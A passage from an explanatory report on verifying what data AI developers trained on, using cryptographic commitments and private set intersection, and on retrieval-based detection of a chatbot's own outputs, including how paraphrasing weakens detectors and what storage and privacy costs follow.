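Court-ordered inspection gives the parties' experts access that no public tool offers, but the public sees much less. For example, the full version of OpenAI's October brief is under seal. An author who isn't part of a lawsuit can read the public filings but can't repeat the search.

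### Commitments and private queries

Cryptography could let outsiders check some claims without seeing the corpus. A developer can publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the training data in advance. The usual method is a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes every document, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one 32-byte code remains. Changing any document would change that code.

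To prove that a document is in the corpus, the developer reveals the hashes needed to recompute the code from that document. For Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, this takes 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte. If someone has checked that the whole list of hashes is sorted, the developer can also prove that a document is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that its hash would fall between.

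These proofs apply only to exact documents. A developer could add a space to every article and then truthfully prove that the original version was absent. Committing to short passages instead of whole documents would help but would require a much larger tree.

A commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained only on this data. To test that, an auditor could take saved copies of the model from different points in training, rerun a few randomly chosen stretches, and check that each leads to the next saved copy. Rerunning 1% of Olmo 3's training would cost around $27,500. This would probably expose extra data mixed in throughout training, but not data added in one short stretch. The auditor would need the corpus itself and would have to allow for small numerical differences between computers.

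Private queries address a different problem, that an author may not want to show the developer an unpublished work. A method called private set intersection uses two layers of encryption that can come off in either order:

1. The author's program hashes every 50-token passage of the work, encrypts the hashes and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer adds a second layer of encryption to those hashes and returns them. It also sends the hashes of its own passages, encrypted only with its own key.
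3. The author's program removes the author's layer and looks for hashes that appear in both lists.

The developer never sees the author's text, and the author learns only which passages match. A software company that keeps its registered code secret, as in Mullin's objection to AB 412, could search a corpus this way.

A corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens has 92 billion non-overlapping passages of this length, and their encrypted hashes would take up 2.9 terabytes, too much to send for each query. If the author compromises by revealing the first 24 bits of each hash, the developer can send only the entries that begin with the same bits, which would be about 80 megabytes for a 500-token article. Google already uses a similar method to check passwords against billions of leaked ones.

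The result still depends on which data the developer loaded. Combining private queries with a commitment would at least stop the developer from using one dataset for audits and presenting another to the public.

### Recognising a provider's own text

The one reference set a chatbot provider could keep complete is the text its own models have written. A teacher or editor could submit a document, and the provider could check whether it resembles a stored output.

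Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), after showing how easily paraphrasing defeats other detectors. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to reword whole paragraphs. Its most thorough rewrites of one model's text reduced detection by DetectGPT, a statistical detector, from 70.3% to 4.6%, and detection of a watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words) from 100% to 57.2%.

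The system searches stored outputs using either embeddings or BM25 keyword scores, and the keyword scores worked better. Krishna and colleagues set the threshold so that the system wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, then tested it on two collections of 15 million outputs. It recognised 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. It recognised less than 25% of texts at 20 tokens, but the rate rose with length and levelled off at around 50 tokens.

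Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would need 5 terabytes of storage a month. At 3 billion responses a day, the text would now take up about 5.5 terabytes a day. A year's text would take up 2 petabytes and cost about $170,000 a month to store at the rate used for full-text indexes.

Accuracy at this scale is harder to predict. When the Wikipedia collection grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the detection rate fell from 90% to 80.4%. A collection of one month of responses would be 6,000 times larger than that. If each further fifteenfold increase lowered the rate by another ten points, it would fall to about 50%. The drop might be much smaller, since the same growth in the book collection lowered the rate by only one point.

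False positives are a problem even in a small collection. At a rate of 1%, a university checking 100,000 student-written essays would wrongly flag 1,000. Krishna and colleagues consider 1% too high for practical use. A provider could avoid nearly all of these errors by reporting only long exact matches, but anyone could then escape detection by changing a few words.

Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the search. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced detection by 75%. It is unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning. *SEFD* (2024) describes a system that counters repeated paraphrasing by updating its collection of stored texts. If a new text resembles a stored one but seems human to an ordinary detector, the system treats it as a paraphrase and replaces the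 stored text with the new one. It can then compare the next paraphrase with a more similar text. However, a wrong match would put a human text into the collection and could lead to further false accusations.

No provider can search the outputs of a model that people run on their own computers. Searching a hosted chatbot's outputs requires keeping conversations that users may want to delete. A public checking service could reveal some of these conversations, because anyone who guessed the contents of a private letter could submit the guess and learn whether the chatbot had written something similar.
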